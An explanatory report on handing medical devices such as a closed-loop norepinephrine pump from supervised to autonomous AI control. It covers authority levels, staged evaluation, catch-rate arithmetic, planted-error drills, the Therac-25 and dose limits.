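# Moving medical devices from supervised to autonomous AI control: stages, safeguards and proof of reliability

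## What does it mean to hand control of a medical device to an AI?

Some medical devices now adjust a drug, a ventilator or an electrical stimulus as the patient's condition changes, or answer a clinical question, such as whether an X-ray is normal, without a clinician approving each step. Developers usually begin with supervised operation, in which the device proposes or acts while a clinician or the patient reviews its decisions, or watches and can step in. In autonomous operation, the device's decisions take effect without a person reviewing them or watching for errors. In the handover from supervised to autonomous operation, a person gives the device authority over a defined decision.

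### A pump that follows blood pressure

Norepinephrine raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure collapses during a severe infection, can need a continuous infusion of it for days, and staff normally adjust the rate by hand. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) cites observational data in which patients on norepinephrine spent about half their treatment time outside the intended pressure range.

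*Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* (Merouani, Guignard and colleagues, 2008) compared manual adjustment of norepinephrine with an automatic pump in 39 patients at a French intensive care unit. The sensor was a bedside monitor that read the pressure in an artery every ten seconds. Every seven minutes, the algorithm, running on a computer, took the median of the last 42 readings so that a flushed line or a blood sample would not distort the figure. It compared that pressure, and its recent change, with a target of 65 to 75 mmHg and computed a new infusion rate. The actuator, a motorised syringe, delivered the drug at that rate. The patient's blood vessels responded, which changed the pressure, and the monitor measured it again.

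A machine that works this way is a closed-loop device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) applies the same scheme of sensor, algorithm, actuator and patient to anaesthesia machines, ventilators and insulin pumps. It adds disturbances to the scheme, such as a meal, a second drug or a change of position, which can shift the measured variable even when the device has done nothing.

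Delay is the main difficulty in any such loop. Merouani and colleagues chose the seven-minute interval by judgement, then found during the trial that pressure peaked about 15 minutes after the infusion rate did, and recommended 15 minutes for later studies. Their pump therefore often computed a new dose before the last one had taken full effect. Felippe and colleagues explain that a controller working from outdated information keeps correcting for its own earlier errors, which can make the pressure swing.

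Continuous control requires a different kind of supervision from a single decision. The median patient on the automatic pump needed norepinephrine for 28.5 hours, which at one adjustment every seven minutes comes to about 240 dosing decisions. Each one is small, and the next measurement can correct it unless the sensor is wrong, in which case all the decisions err in the same direction. Software that reads a chest X-ray makes one decision per case, with no second measurement to correct it. If it wrongly calls the film normal, the patient may go home, and the mistake lasts until symptoms or another scan reveal it. A radiologist can reread every film, but nobody can sensibly approve 240 dose changes, so supervising the pump mostly means watching the patient and answering alarms.

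### Levels of authority

Between a device that only calculates and one that acts alone lie several intermediate arrangements. The table applies them to the norepinephrine pump.

| Level | What happens to the device's decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Staff never see it, and care does not change | The computer stores the rate it would have set |
| Advisory | A clinician reads it and decides | A screen suggests a rate, and a nurse sets the pump |
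| Acting after approval | It takes effect once a clinician confirms it | The nurse presses "accept", and the pump changes |
| Acting under watch | It takes effect at once, while a person watches and can stop it | The pump changes its own rate at a staffed bedside |
| Acting alone | It takes effect, and nobody reviews it or watches for errors | The pump changes its own rate, and staff come only if it calls them |

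One device can operate at two levels of autonomy at the same time. Under supervision, the French pump could raise or lower the rate by up to 20% at each step without approval. If two consecutive steps added up to a change of more than 40%, and the infusion was running above 1 mg per hour, an alarm sounded and a clinician had to assess the patient and accept or refuse the change. It is therefore often better to ask which decisions a device may make alone than whether it is autonomous.

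Published scales divide the range from supervised to autonomous control differently. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sorts medical AI agents into three levels, and the clinician can still override the agent at the middle one. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) uses four levels to classify 8,532 AI trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov up to the end of April 2026. Level 1 systems run silently, Level 2 systems advise, and Level 3 systems are part of the hospital's workflow and send alerts or reorder queues. Level 4 systems change a treatment setting, such as an infusion rate, without a person authorising each adjustment.

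Rokach counts 184 trials at Level 4, about 2% of the total. Roughly 125 to 130 of them concern blood glucose, mostly through insulin pumps. About ten test closed-loop anaesthesia or sedation, about ten automate ventilation or oxygen, and about six control blood pressure. The figures are approximate because the language model Claude assigned the levels from the free text of the registry entries. Only six trials in the same dataset received a stricter label, "semi-autonomous clinical operation". Rokach attributes the difference to inconsistent wording in the registry and trusts the larger number. By either count the share is tiny, and the trials are concentrated in treatments that can be adjusted using a single measurable signal.

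Level 4 includes pumps that act under supervision as well as pumps that act alone, so 184 is not the number of unsupervised devices. It also requires the software to change a physiological treatment setting, which excludes a program that signs off normal X-rays by itself, no matter how little supervision it has.

### Three ways to drop human override

A person overrides a device by rejecting, changing or stopping what it decided to do. Proposals to "drop human override" conflate three changes with very different consequences.

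A hospital may stop requiring staff to approve each decision the device makes, while still having them watch it work. The French pump had already reached this point for its small steps. The hospital may also stop having staff watch the device live, in which case people learn of problems from an alarm, a later audit or the patient. The most drastic change is to remove the ability to intervene, so that a person who sees an error cannot stop it.

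Developers commonly aim to end human review, and often live monitoring too, because these take up staff time. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, gives the example of closed-loop ventilators that would let caregivers look after more patients during a pandemic. Caregivers could still have a way to stop the ventilators without losing that benefit. Devices that nobody can stop in time are rare outside implants and emergency equipment. An implanted defibrillator detects a lethal heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, to a patient who may already be unconscious, so waiting for permission would defeat its purpose. Fully automatic external defibrillators, which bystanders attach to someone in cardiac arrest, also deliver the shock without anyone pressing a button.

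Speed can also hand control to a device without anyone having planned it. Agler lists, as one risk of autonomy, a machine error that takes effect before the user can interrupt it. If a robot completes a cut in a fifth of a second, a surgeon standing next to it can't realistically press the stop button in time. The norepinephrine pump works slowly enough that someone watching it has minutes to act.

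Fallback is a separate safeguard from override, in which a person steps in. In a fallback, the device itself stops automatic control and either switches to a safer preset mode or hands control to a person. FDA ties the term to the detection of a fault, and a device can't fall back from a problem it doesn't detect. A disconnected cable is easy to detect, but a pressure sensor that drifts slowly out of calibration is much harder. Felippe and colleagues warn that drift can cause persistent under- or over-treatment while the control curve looks smooth. A nurse may notice a problem that the pump misses because the patient is pale and confused. Once live supervision ends, fallback has to cover the problems a nurse would have caught, and someone still has to be near enough to take over when the device stops automatic control.

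### Fixed rules and learned models

The French pump used fuzzy logic, a set of rules that people write in advance and that apply by degrees, so that a pressure can count as partly low. Merouani and colleagues described this as a form of artificial intelligence. Today the term more often means a learned model, whose behaviour comes from fitting many numerical parameters to data rather than from rules that people wrote. A developer can freeze such a model before use so that it stops learning.

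The contrast is clearest beside a very simple fixed rule. Felippe and colleagues describe a controller for phenylephrine, another drug that raises blood pressure, which sets the infusion at

(10 − *e*) × 3 millilitres per hour,

where *e* is the percentage by which the pressure exceeds its target, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 60. On target, the patient receives 30 millilitres per hour. At 10% above target the infusion stops, and at 10% below it reaches the maximum. Anyone can work out what this controller will do at every possible pressure.

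Engineers also have standard tests of whether a linear system run by a simple linear controller will settle or keep swinging. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* that these tests do not carry over directly to neural networks. Even when the network has only one neuron, deciding whether the system will settle is in general NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it for every case in a practical amount of time. Particular networks can still be certified as stable, and the same paper improves a method for doing so.

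Checking the network by itself is not enough either, because doses accumulate. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, built a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Existing tools can verify that a network's output stays within limits for a given range of inputs, but they take no account of what the drug does in the body afterwards. The team therefore looked for a condition on each single dose that would protect the patient for the whole course of treatment. If *c* is the concentration now, *f*(*c*) the dose that the network chooses, and *P* the highest concentration that this dose would cause by itself, the condition is

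*c* + *P*(*f*(*c*)) ≤ *C*safe, for every *c* up to *C*safe.

Each dose may raise the total by no more than the amount left below the limit. If every dose follows this rule and comes after the previous one has peaked, the total never exceeds the limit, however long treatment lasts. The team proved this conclusion using a proof assistant, a program that checks every line of a mathematical argument.

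The guarantee holds only for a model of a patient. That model treats the body as one well-mixed volume and the drug as an oral dose absorbed gradually, whereas hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. Fixed rules have the same limit. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) presents a designed insulin control law with a formal safety guarantee, but the proof covers a three-variable model of glucose and insulin, and extending it to more realistic models is future work. No one has such a proof for a real patient, but a fixed rule does leave a smaller gap between what the designer meant and what the device computes.

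Learned models carry a further risk from their training data. Developers seldom let a model experiment on patients, so they train it, and often test it, on old records. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined one routine step, the sorting of irregular hospital records into equal time slots. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell into the same slot in real intensive-care data, the sorting reversed their order more than 70% of the time, so the glucose level seemed to result from the dose it had prompted. They then trained insulin-dosing models on simulated records and tried them on 30 virtual patients. Tests on the slotted records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved with the virtual patients. With four-hour slots, every model did worse than the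 simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from.

Models trained on the unsorted records did better, and retrospective tests of them were fairly accurate, so the fault came from how the data were handled and was avoidable. But retrospective testing, the usual check, did not reveal it. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of this kind of model and found that 45 had relied on historical data alone and only three had run a prospective trial in people.

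Fixed rules can still perform badly. Felippe and colleagues report that when developers of a rule-based pump for obstetric patients added a rule that responded to the trend in blood pressure, the median error rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, probably because the rule amplified noise from the finger sensor. But a team can read such a rule, find the fault and remove it. Developers of learned controllers also have less regulatory advice to follow. FDA states that its closed-loop guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and asks developers to discuss their plans with the agency.

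### Reliability, safety and effectiveness

Vouching for a device can involve up to three separate claims. A device is reliable if it consistently does what its designers intended, even when a signal degrades or a command reaches the pump late. It is safe if it seldom causes serious harm. It is effective if patients do at least as well with it as under ordinary care. A vancomycin controller that never gave any drug would meet the overdose condition above but would not be effective, because it would leave the infection untreated.

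The strength of the evidence for the three can differ widely, as it does for blood-pressure pumps. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials with a total of 215 patients. The pumps kept pressure in the target range for about 34 percentage points more of the time than manual adjustment did (95% confidence interval 20 to 47). This is strong evidence that the pumps control pressure well under trial conditions, which is one part of reliability.

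The same trials show very little about safety. Three of them reported major adverse events, and the pooled risk with the pump was 0.73 times the risk with manual care, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 3.44. The pump could therefore prevent most serious complications or triple them. No trial found a significant difference in the length of intensive care. The French pump halved the median time on norepinephrine, from 57.5 hours to 28.5, but seven patients in each group died within 28 days. With about 20 patients in each group, the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference in survival. All six trials took place in operating theatres or intensive care units, so their safety figures come from pumps used with trained staff close by.

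## What does each stage of the handover prove, and what does it hide?

The blood-pressure trials tested the pumps and the staff together. A developer who wants to remove the staff must learn how the device would perform alone. The usual route has seven stages: retrospective testing on old records, simulation, silent mode, advice, action after approval, action under supervision, and autonomy for a narrow class of cases.

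Several groups have proposed stages for moving medical AI from supervised to autonomous control. *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) adapts a five-stage method for evaluating new surgical techniques to AI in radiology and neurosurgery. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes four phases, with osteoporosis care as its example. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels of authority that a system has to earn. These are frameworks, not trials, and none shows that patients fare better when a hospital follows its stages.

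They do agree on the main principle that a device gains authority only by meeting criteria written in advance. Saini and colleagues want developers to fix the thresholds before they start tuning the model, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. Xu and colleagues add that each transition needs a named clinical owner, a named technical owner, a procedure for reversing it, and a list of unresolved risks.

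### Old records and virtual patients

Retrospective testing shows whether a model's decisions look right on past cases. It endangers nobody and can cover thousands of patients, so it is the natural place to begin. Rokach places 3,259 of the registered AI trials, or 38%, at this stage.

Testing on old records is limited because they contain only the results of treatments that clinicians chose. If the model would have given more norepinephrine than the nurse did, the record cannot show what the patient's blood pressure would have done. Data preparation can also make the model look better than it is, as the insulin-dosing experiments with time slots showed. Saini and colleagues point out that an algorithm may have learned from millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live use, so they refuse to measure its maturity by counting patients.

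Simulation is the first stage in which the device must respond to the effects of its own doses, because a virtual patient reacts to each one. Developers can also block a line or let a sensor drift, which they could not do to a real patient. But the simulation cannot test the device against physiology that its builders left out of the virtual patient.

In *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors*, for example, the developers used the same patient database to design both the controller that gave the fluid and part of the simulator that tested it. They acknowledged that if the data were wrong, the controller might still work in the simulator because the simulator would contain the same mistake. They considered the overlap unavoidable, since both designs needed the best information available. As a partial check, they made the controller's main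 input signal an unreliable predictor of the virtual patient's response to fluid, and the controller kept working. This is useful evidence that the controller can handle a noisy signal, but weaker evidence about any other error in the simulator.

### Silent mode

In silent mode, a frozen model runs unseen on live patient data. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, notes that besides accuracy they can test whether the data are available, the system keeps running, and answers arrive early enough to be useful.

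A model can perform much worse on live data than on old records. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction above one without, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages had shifted, the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, and the images came in a different format. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent silent datasets. Independent data were essential because a team can't use the same silent data both to repair a model and to show that the repair worked.

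Silent trials can also help a hospital prepare the documents it needs before going live. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a UK hospital trust ran its X-ray software in a silent trial, then used the findings to choose the settings and prepare its formal safety case.

Reviews have found that the quality of silent trials varies. *STEP* cites a scoping review that identified 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a summary by the institution that led the review, reports huge variation in how teams ran the trials and what they measured. Some teams chose measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. No formal guidelines exist, but some of the reviewers belong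 to a project that is writing guidance, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory. The project's earlier paper, by McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, called the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap.

Rokach counts far more silent studies, 1,802 of the registered trials. The difference probably comes partly from trials without published results and partly from a looser definition of a silent study.

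A silent trial, however well run, cannot show how people will behave once they see the output. The X-ray study's design removed the risk of automation bias, according to the paper, so the study could not measure that bias.

Silent testing has an additional problem with closed-loop devices. If the French norepinephrine pump had run silently, the patient would have received the nurse's rate, and the pump's next reading would have shown the effect of that rate instead of its own. A typical patient would have yielded about 240 separate dose recommendations, none of them a response to the effect of an earlier one. Such a test can expose an absurd dose, but it can't show whether the pump's own doses would accumulate or make the pressure swing.

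### Advice, approval and watching

Evidence becomes scarcer once the output can affect care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development, found by searching four databases. Few followed systems in live use, and most of the live evidence came from high-income countries and from radiology. The review left out regulators' databases and manufacturers' reports, so it may have missed some monitoring.

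At the advisory stage, a hospital learns whether clinicians understand the suggestions, follow them and give better care as a result. Saini and colleagues use the example of software that outlines a brain tumour before surgery. They would measure the time to an approved outline, how often surgeons correct or reject it, changes to the surgical plan, workload and adverse events, and would also interview staff. But clinicians who have seen a suggestion no longer decide independently, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would have reached the same conclusion without it.

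In the action-after-approval stage, the device changes the treatment once a person approves. The hospital can now check that the pump delivers the approved rate and that the patient responds as expected. However, an approval doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the change. Waiting for approval also adds a delay that will disappear when the pump runs alone. If nurses take four minutes to confirm each change, the trial has tested a pump that responds four minutes later than the autonomous one will.

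Under supervision, the device carries out its own sequence of decisions on a real patient, which silent mode could not test. This stage gives the best available evidence of how well the device controls the patient's condition. But the results also depend on the supervisor, who steps in when things go wrong and is there to take over whenever the device falls back.

In the final stage, the hospital stops reviewing and watching a narrow class of decisions, such as small rate changes in patients whose pressure has been stable for hours. The hospital then learns how the device performs without help, but only in the cases the hospital chose, which are usually the easy ones. It also finds errors later, through outcomes and audits.

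*ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical coordination software, would grant autonomy separately for each combination of task, care pathway version and hospital unit. Under that rule, a pump approved to run autonomously in one intensive care unit would need separate approval in the next. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* identifies the move from advice to delegated action as the critical transition, where demands for safety and accountability begin to increase.

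### Gates and ways back

The table gives a sample gate and step-back rule for each stage, again for a norepinephrine pump. The numbers in it are illustrative, because Saini and colleagues state their criteria in words rather than numbers, and Zabolotnii and colleagues leave the acceptable thresholds to later work.

| Stage | Sample gate to the next stage | When to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective testing | On records from two hospitals that supplied no training data, no proposed rate breaks the dose limits, in any patient group | The team finds a fault in its data preparation: retest on fresh records |
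| Simulation | The pump holds pressure in range despite a drifting sensor and a delayed drug, on a simulator that another team built from other data | A real patient responds in a way the simulator cannot reproduce: rebuild it and repeat |
| Silent mode | For eight weeks the pump computes a usable rate at 99% of its steps, and blinded reviewers find no unexplained dangerous error | The sensor, the software or the mix of patients changes: start the count again |
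| Advice | Blinded reviewers judge the pump's proposals at least as safe as the nurses' own choices, and nurses catch 90% of planted errors | Nurses accept more proposals but catch fewer planted errors: return to silent mode |
| Action after approval | The pump delivers every approved rate on time, and nurses still catch 90% of planted errors | A nurse approves a dangerous dose: return to advice until the cause is known |
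| Action under watch | The dangerous-error rate is below the limit for unsupervised use, even when every rescue counts as a harm | Rescues exceed a preset rate, or a patient suffers serious harm: require approval again |
| Autonomy for a narrow class | To widen the class: outcomes at least match ordinary care, and the new cases have passed every earlier gate | The pump acts outside its class, or a safety measure crosses its limit: resume live watching at once |

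The most explicit rules for moving up and down come from outside medicine, in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026). Weber and Taneja, who work at a start-up, designed them for general AI agents. Their system divides an agent's work into consecutive windows and calculates the share of outputs in each that a person had to correct. The agent moves up if this correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier and below a fixed ceiling, any automatic quality score passes its own threshold, and a person then authorises the move. It drops a level without anyone's permission as soon as corrections exceed a limit or its inputs look too unfamiliar, and must qualify again to return. *ClinGuard* has a similar "circuit breaker" that cuts autonomy when a monitored measure crosses its threshold.

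It is sensible for a medical device to lose authority more easily than it gains it, because a late demotion can kill a patient, while a needless one wastes staff time. The promotion rule is less convincing because, taken literally, it would never promote an agent that needed no corrections in either window, since its corrections would not have decreased. Weber and Taneja's small pilot did not test promotion or demotion. It measured output quality, using 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and an AI model as judge.

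Two of the clinical frameworks stop before the step that matters most here, the end of supervision. Clinicians retain control through all four of Xu and colleagues' phases, and Zabolotnii and colleagues require supervision even at their highest level. Their advice therefore covers how to prepare for autonomous operation better than how to end supervision.

### Why a safe record under supervision can mislead

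At that moment the hospital has to predict how often an unsupervised device will hurt someone, and all its live evidence comes from supervised operation. Let *p* be the dangerous-error rate, the share of the device's decisions that would seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected them. Let *c* be the catch rate. Among *N* decisions there are *Np* dangerous errors. The supervisor corrects *Npc* of them, and the remaining *Np*(1 − *c*) reach the patient. The harm rate that the hospital observes is therefore

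*p*(1 − *c*).

Suppose that 1 in 500 of a device's decisions would cause harm if nobody intervened (*p*), and that the supervisor catches 90% of these (*c*). The observed rate is then 1/500 × 1/10, or 1 harm in 5,000 decisions. When supervision ends, *c* falls to zero and the rate rises tenfold to *p*, or 1 in 500, although the device has not changed. In general, the rate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), so the increase is larger if the supervisor was catching a larger share of the harmful decisions.

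Very different devices can produce the same supervised record:

| Catch rate | Dangerous errors in 5,000 decisions | Caught | Harms observed | Harms without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 1 | 100 |

A longer trial would estimate the figure of 1 in 5,000 more precisely, but the hospital still would not know which row it is in.

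The formula is a simplification. It ignores the harm that supervisors do when they overrule a correct decision. It also assumes that the device will meet the same kinds of case after the handover, and that no fallback will catch the errors a person used to catch. A hospital could find *p*, the rate it needs, by adding the errors caught to the errors missed, but its ordinary records do not reliably identify either.

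### Agreement with clinicians

Many evaluations measure how often the device agrees with clinicians instead of counting its errors. Suppose a device and a group of radiologists each misread 4% of chest X-rays when sorting them into normal and abnormal. They agree on 92% of the films if they misread different ones, but on all of them if they misread the same ones, which makes the device look perfect. A device that made no mistakes would agree with the radiologists on only 96% of the films, so it would score worse than one that made all the same errors as they did.

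Comparing a pump's dose adjustments with those of nurses may be an even poorer test in intensive care. If patients on manually adjusted norepinephrine spend about half their time outside the intended blood pressure range, a pump that always matched the nurses would leave them outside it just as often.

*Beyond static risk scores* compared a model's suggestions for preparing patients for surgery with what clinicians had actually done. Among patients who did well, the two matched in 76.2% of cases in one database and 71.8% in another. The paper states that these figures do not estimate benefit. Including only patients with good outcomes makes agreement a slightly better measure of correctness, but many people recover after a poor decision, and the clinicians' choice may not have been the only good one.

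To judge correctness, the hospital needs to know what the device and the clinician each decided before either could influence the other. The device should log its decision, with a time stamp and the software version, before the clinician acts. Ideally, clinicians also commit to their own decision before seeing the device's. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) used this order in a Singapore hospital, where five nurses and five junior doctors could question a chatbot only after finalising their own decisions about a patient due for surgery. The study called this a silent deployment, although staff did read the answers afterwards. This order kept the clinicians' decisions independent, but the participants themselves then marked whether the chatbot matched the senior doctor's advice, which again measures agreement rather than correctness.

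In a blinded review, independent experts receive the case with the device's decision and the clinician's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether either was dangerous. For a closed-loop device, they should see the patient's data only up to the moment of the decision, because people judge a dose more harshly when they know that the patient later collapsed. Reviewers should also look at cases in which the device and the clinician agreed, or the review will miss mistakes that both made.

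Experts can miss the same things the AI misses, so the hospital also has to follow what happens to patients. If an AI X-ray reader and a radiologist both call a film normal, a cancer diagnosis eight months later may be the first sign that both were wrong. Follow-up is slow, and it works less well in intensive care, where a patient may deteriorate for many reasons unrelated to the last dose.

### Overrides and planted errors

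Saini and colleagues want hospitals to monitor overrides, and Zabolotnii and colleagues include the override rate (the share of outputs that a human reviewer changed) among their measures. But overrides are an imperfect record of the device's mistakes. A clinician may change a dose out of habit, by mistake, or because of something the patient said that never reached the device. Other clinicians accept a dangerous dose without looking, so the device's mistake produces no override.

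The override count can fall while harm rises. In the earlier example, a dangerous-error rate of 1 in 500 gives 20 dangerous errors in 10,000 decisions. If supervisors catch 90% of them, they correct 18 and two patients are harmed. If supervisors grow used to the device and their catch rate falls to 50%, they correct ten and ten patients are harmed. The override count has nearly halved, but harm has risen fivefold. A device that had improved to about 1 dangerous error in 900 would also produce ten corrections at the original catch rate, with about one patient harmed. If clinicians make another 300 changes out of personal preference, the total falls from 318 to 310 in either case, a drop that hardly anyone would notice.

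Weber and Taneja concede this weakness in their promotion rule. A low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. To tell the two apart, they recommend seeded checks, in which the hospital plants known errors among the device's real proposals and counts how many the supervisors catch. This measures *c* directly. Rereading accepted decisions would also work in principle, but if 1 in 5,000 contained a missed error, reviewers would have to reread about 5,000 cases to find each one.

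Suppose supervisors catch 180 of 200 planted errors. The estimated catch rate, *c*, is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%. The factor 1/(1 − *c*) magnifies this fairly small uncertainty, so ending supervision could multiply harm by anything from about 7 to 15.

Errors planted to test staff must never reach a patient. While people still approve each action, the software can cancel a planted dose after the nurse has accepted it and then tell her. Once the pump acts immediately, there is no time to cancel the dose, so drills have to move to a simulator, where staff know that they are being tested and probably pay more attention. In both settings, the drill measures only how well people catch the errors that its designers thought of. A tenfold overdose is easier to invent and to spot than a slightly high dose caused by a drifting sensor, and the catch rate for one may not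 predict the catch rate for the other.

### What a corrected dose hides

After someone corrects an error in reading a chest X-ray, another expert can still check the original film. In a closed loop, the correction changes the patient. Suppose a nurse sees the blood pressure falling, stops the pump's planned reduction and raises the rate by hand, and the pressure recovers. The record would be the same whether she saved the patient's life or the pump would have reversed itself seven minutes later and the patient would have been fine.

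Analysts can't solve this by choosing which data to include. If they keep the episode, they credit the pump with a recovery that the nurse brought about. Dropping it also makes the pump look better than it is, because the remaining data cover only periods when nobody felt a need to step in.

Trials of painkillers have a similar problem, because patients in too much pain may take a rescue drug, and their later pain scores then reflect both medicines. *Standard rescue medication adjustments produce biased estimates of analgesic efficacy* tested the usual statistical corrections on simulated trials, where each patient's pain without rescue was known, and found that they gave biased answers. The paper proposed reducing the bias by filling in several plausible pain scores for the time after rescue. With both pumps and painkillers, the rescue happens because the patient is doing badly, so the missing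 information is concentrated in the cases that matter most.

One remedy is simulated replay. The team fits a simulator to the patient's data up to the moment of the correction, then uses it to work out what would have happened if the device's original decision had stood. The team should repeat this many times with different assumptions, because a single replay gives a false impression of certainty. If the virtual patient recovers in nearly all the runs, the nurse's action was probably unnecessary, but the team should count a dangerous error if blood pressure collapses in a third of them. Like any simulation, replay is least trustworthy for patients who respond in unusual ways, and they may well be the ones who needed rescue.

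Another approach, off-policy evaluation, uses only records of real patients. It estimates how they would have fared under the device's decisions, relying on cases in which clinicians happened to do what the device would have done. *AI as an intervention* recommends it, alongside silent trials, as preparation for an expensive randomised trial. The records must include everything that influenced the clinicians' choices. The method also works poorly for long sequences of decisions. If a nurse had a 95% chance of matching the pump at each step, independent of the other steps, she would match it at all 240 steps for only about one patient in 220,000. Analysts can compare shorter stretches, but then they learn less about how errors build up.

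### The Therac-25

The best-known case of a safeguard that concealed a device's errors involves the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine with no AI, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Leveson's *Medical Devices* recounts that it massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, and the X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current. A turntable positioned the parts that made each beam safe, and a strong beam could kill a patient if the wrong parts were in front of it.

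The Therac-20, an earlier model, could work without its computer, which only added convenience. Independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and moved many of the checks to software, including some code reused from the older machines.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs two fatal overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The centre had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 radiation machine over two years without a serious accident. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change made during that time. The machine stopped, showing the message "Malfunction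 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The patient should have received 180 rads, but simulations of the accident later put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after his treatment, the same fault caused an overdose in a second patient, who died on 1 May.

The person supervising the machine had almost no chance of catching the error. The patient was in a shielded room, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The dose sensors were saturated and gave a low reading. Leveson adds that the machine routinely paused. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in one of the accidents said her training had led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible.

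After the Tyler deaths, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated why his centre's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. This sometimes happened three times a week, then stopped for months. Borger found that the students edited the settings in unusual ways, which triggered the same software error that had killed the patients in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt.

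Those circuits had a catch rate close to 100% for this error, and the harm rate was zero however often the software failed. The absence of injuries was therefore no help in estimating *p*. The blown fuses were useful evidence because each was a caught error, but for years users treated them as a nuisance. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justification. Leveson describes the software as highly reliable, since it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and argues that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

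The parallel with a learned model under human supervision is imperfect, because a hardware interlock is faster and more consistent than a nurse, and the faulty code followed fixed rules. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming a single bug. After the first Tyler accident, an AECL engineer reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the hospital put it back into service. The recall that led to extensive design changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors, came only after the sixth accident, in 1987.

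## How do performance bounds and fallback protect patients while evidence is gathered?

The Therac-20's protective circuits kept patients safe because they worked even when the software was wrong. A developer who does not yet know how often a learned controller makes dangerous errors can add similar protection. Performance bounds limit what the device may do and when, and fallback takes over when automatic control fails. They reduce the harm the controller's errors can do while the hospital finds out how common those errors are, without making the controller itself more accurate.

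FDA's closed-loop guidance includes most of these safeguards, though it makes no specific recommendations on machine learning. The International Electrotechnical Commission's matching technical standard, IEC 60601-1-10 (IEC, 2020), explicitly covers neural networks. According to *closed loop systems*, a summary by the consultancy Johner Institute, the standard requires manufacturers to analyse disturbances, log the device's variables and, where necessary, limit the range of its outputs. The standard applies to closed-loop devices in general, so it does not set the limits for a particular drug.

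### Limits on starting, dosing and changing the dose

Entrance criteria determine when automatic control may begin. FDA recommends them so that the algorithm starts with enough information about the patient. For the norepinephrine pump, a developer might require ten minutes of clean pressure signal, the current infusion rate, and a clinician's confirmation that the patient isn't bleeding.

Exit criteria cover what the device must report when automatic control ends. A nurse who takes over needs to know how much drug the patient has received and why the pump stopped. If she later restarts it, the pump should prompt her for any doses she gave by hand, or its running total will be too low.

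FDA suggests limits on the dose at any moment, the total dose over time, and the speed of change while the device is running. A developer usually needs all three. The French pump could raise its rate by up to 20% every seven minutes, so eight increases in a row could multiply the rate by 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, in less than an hour. A ceiling on the rate prevents that, but a patient kept at the ceiling for two days could still receive too much in total. The total should include drug that has been given but has not yet acted, or the controller will add new doses while earlier ones are still taking effect.

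Some limits are minimums. An anaesthesia machine should never deliver gas with less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air.

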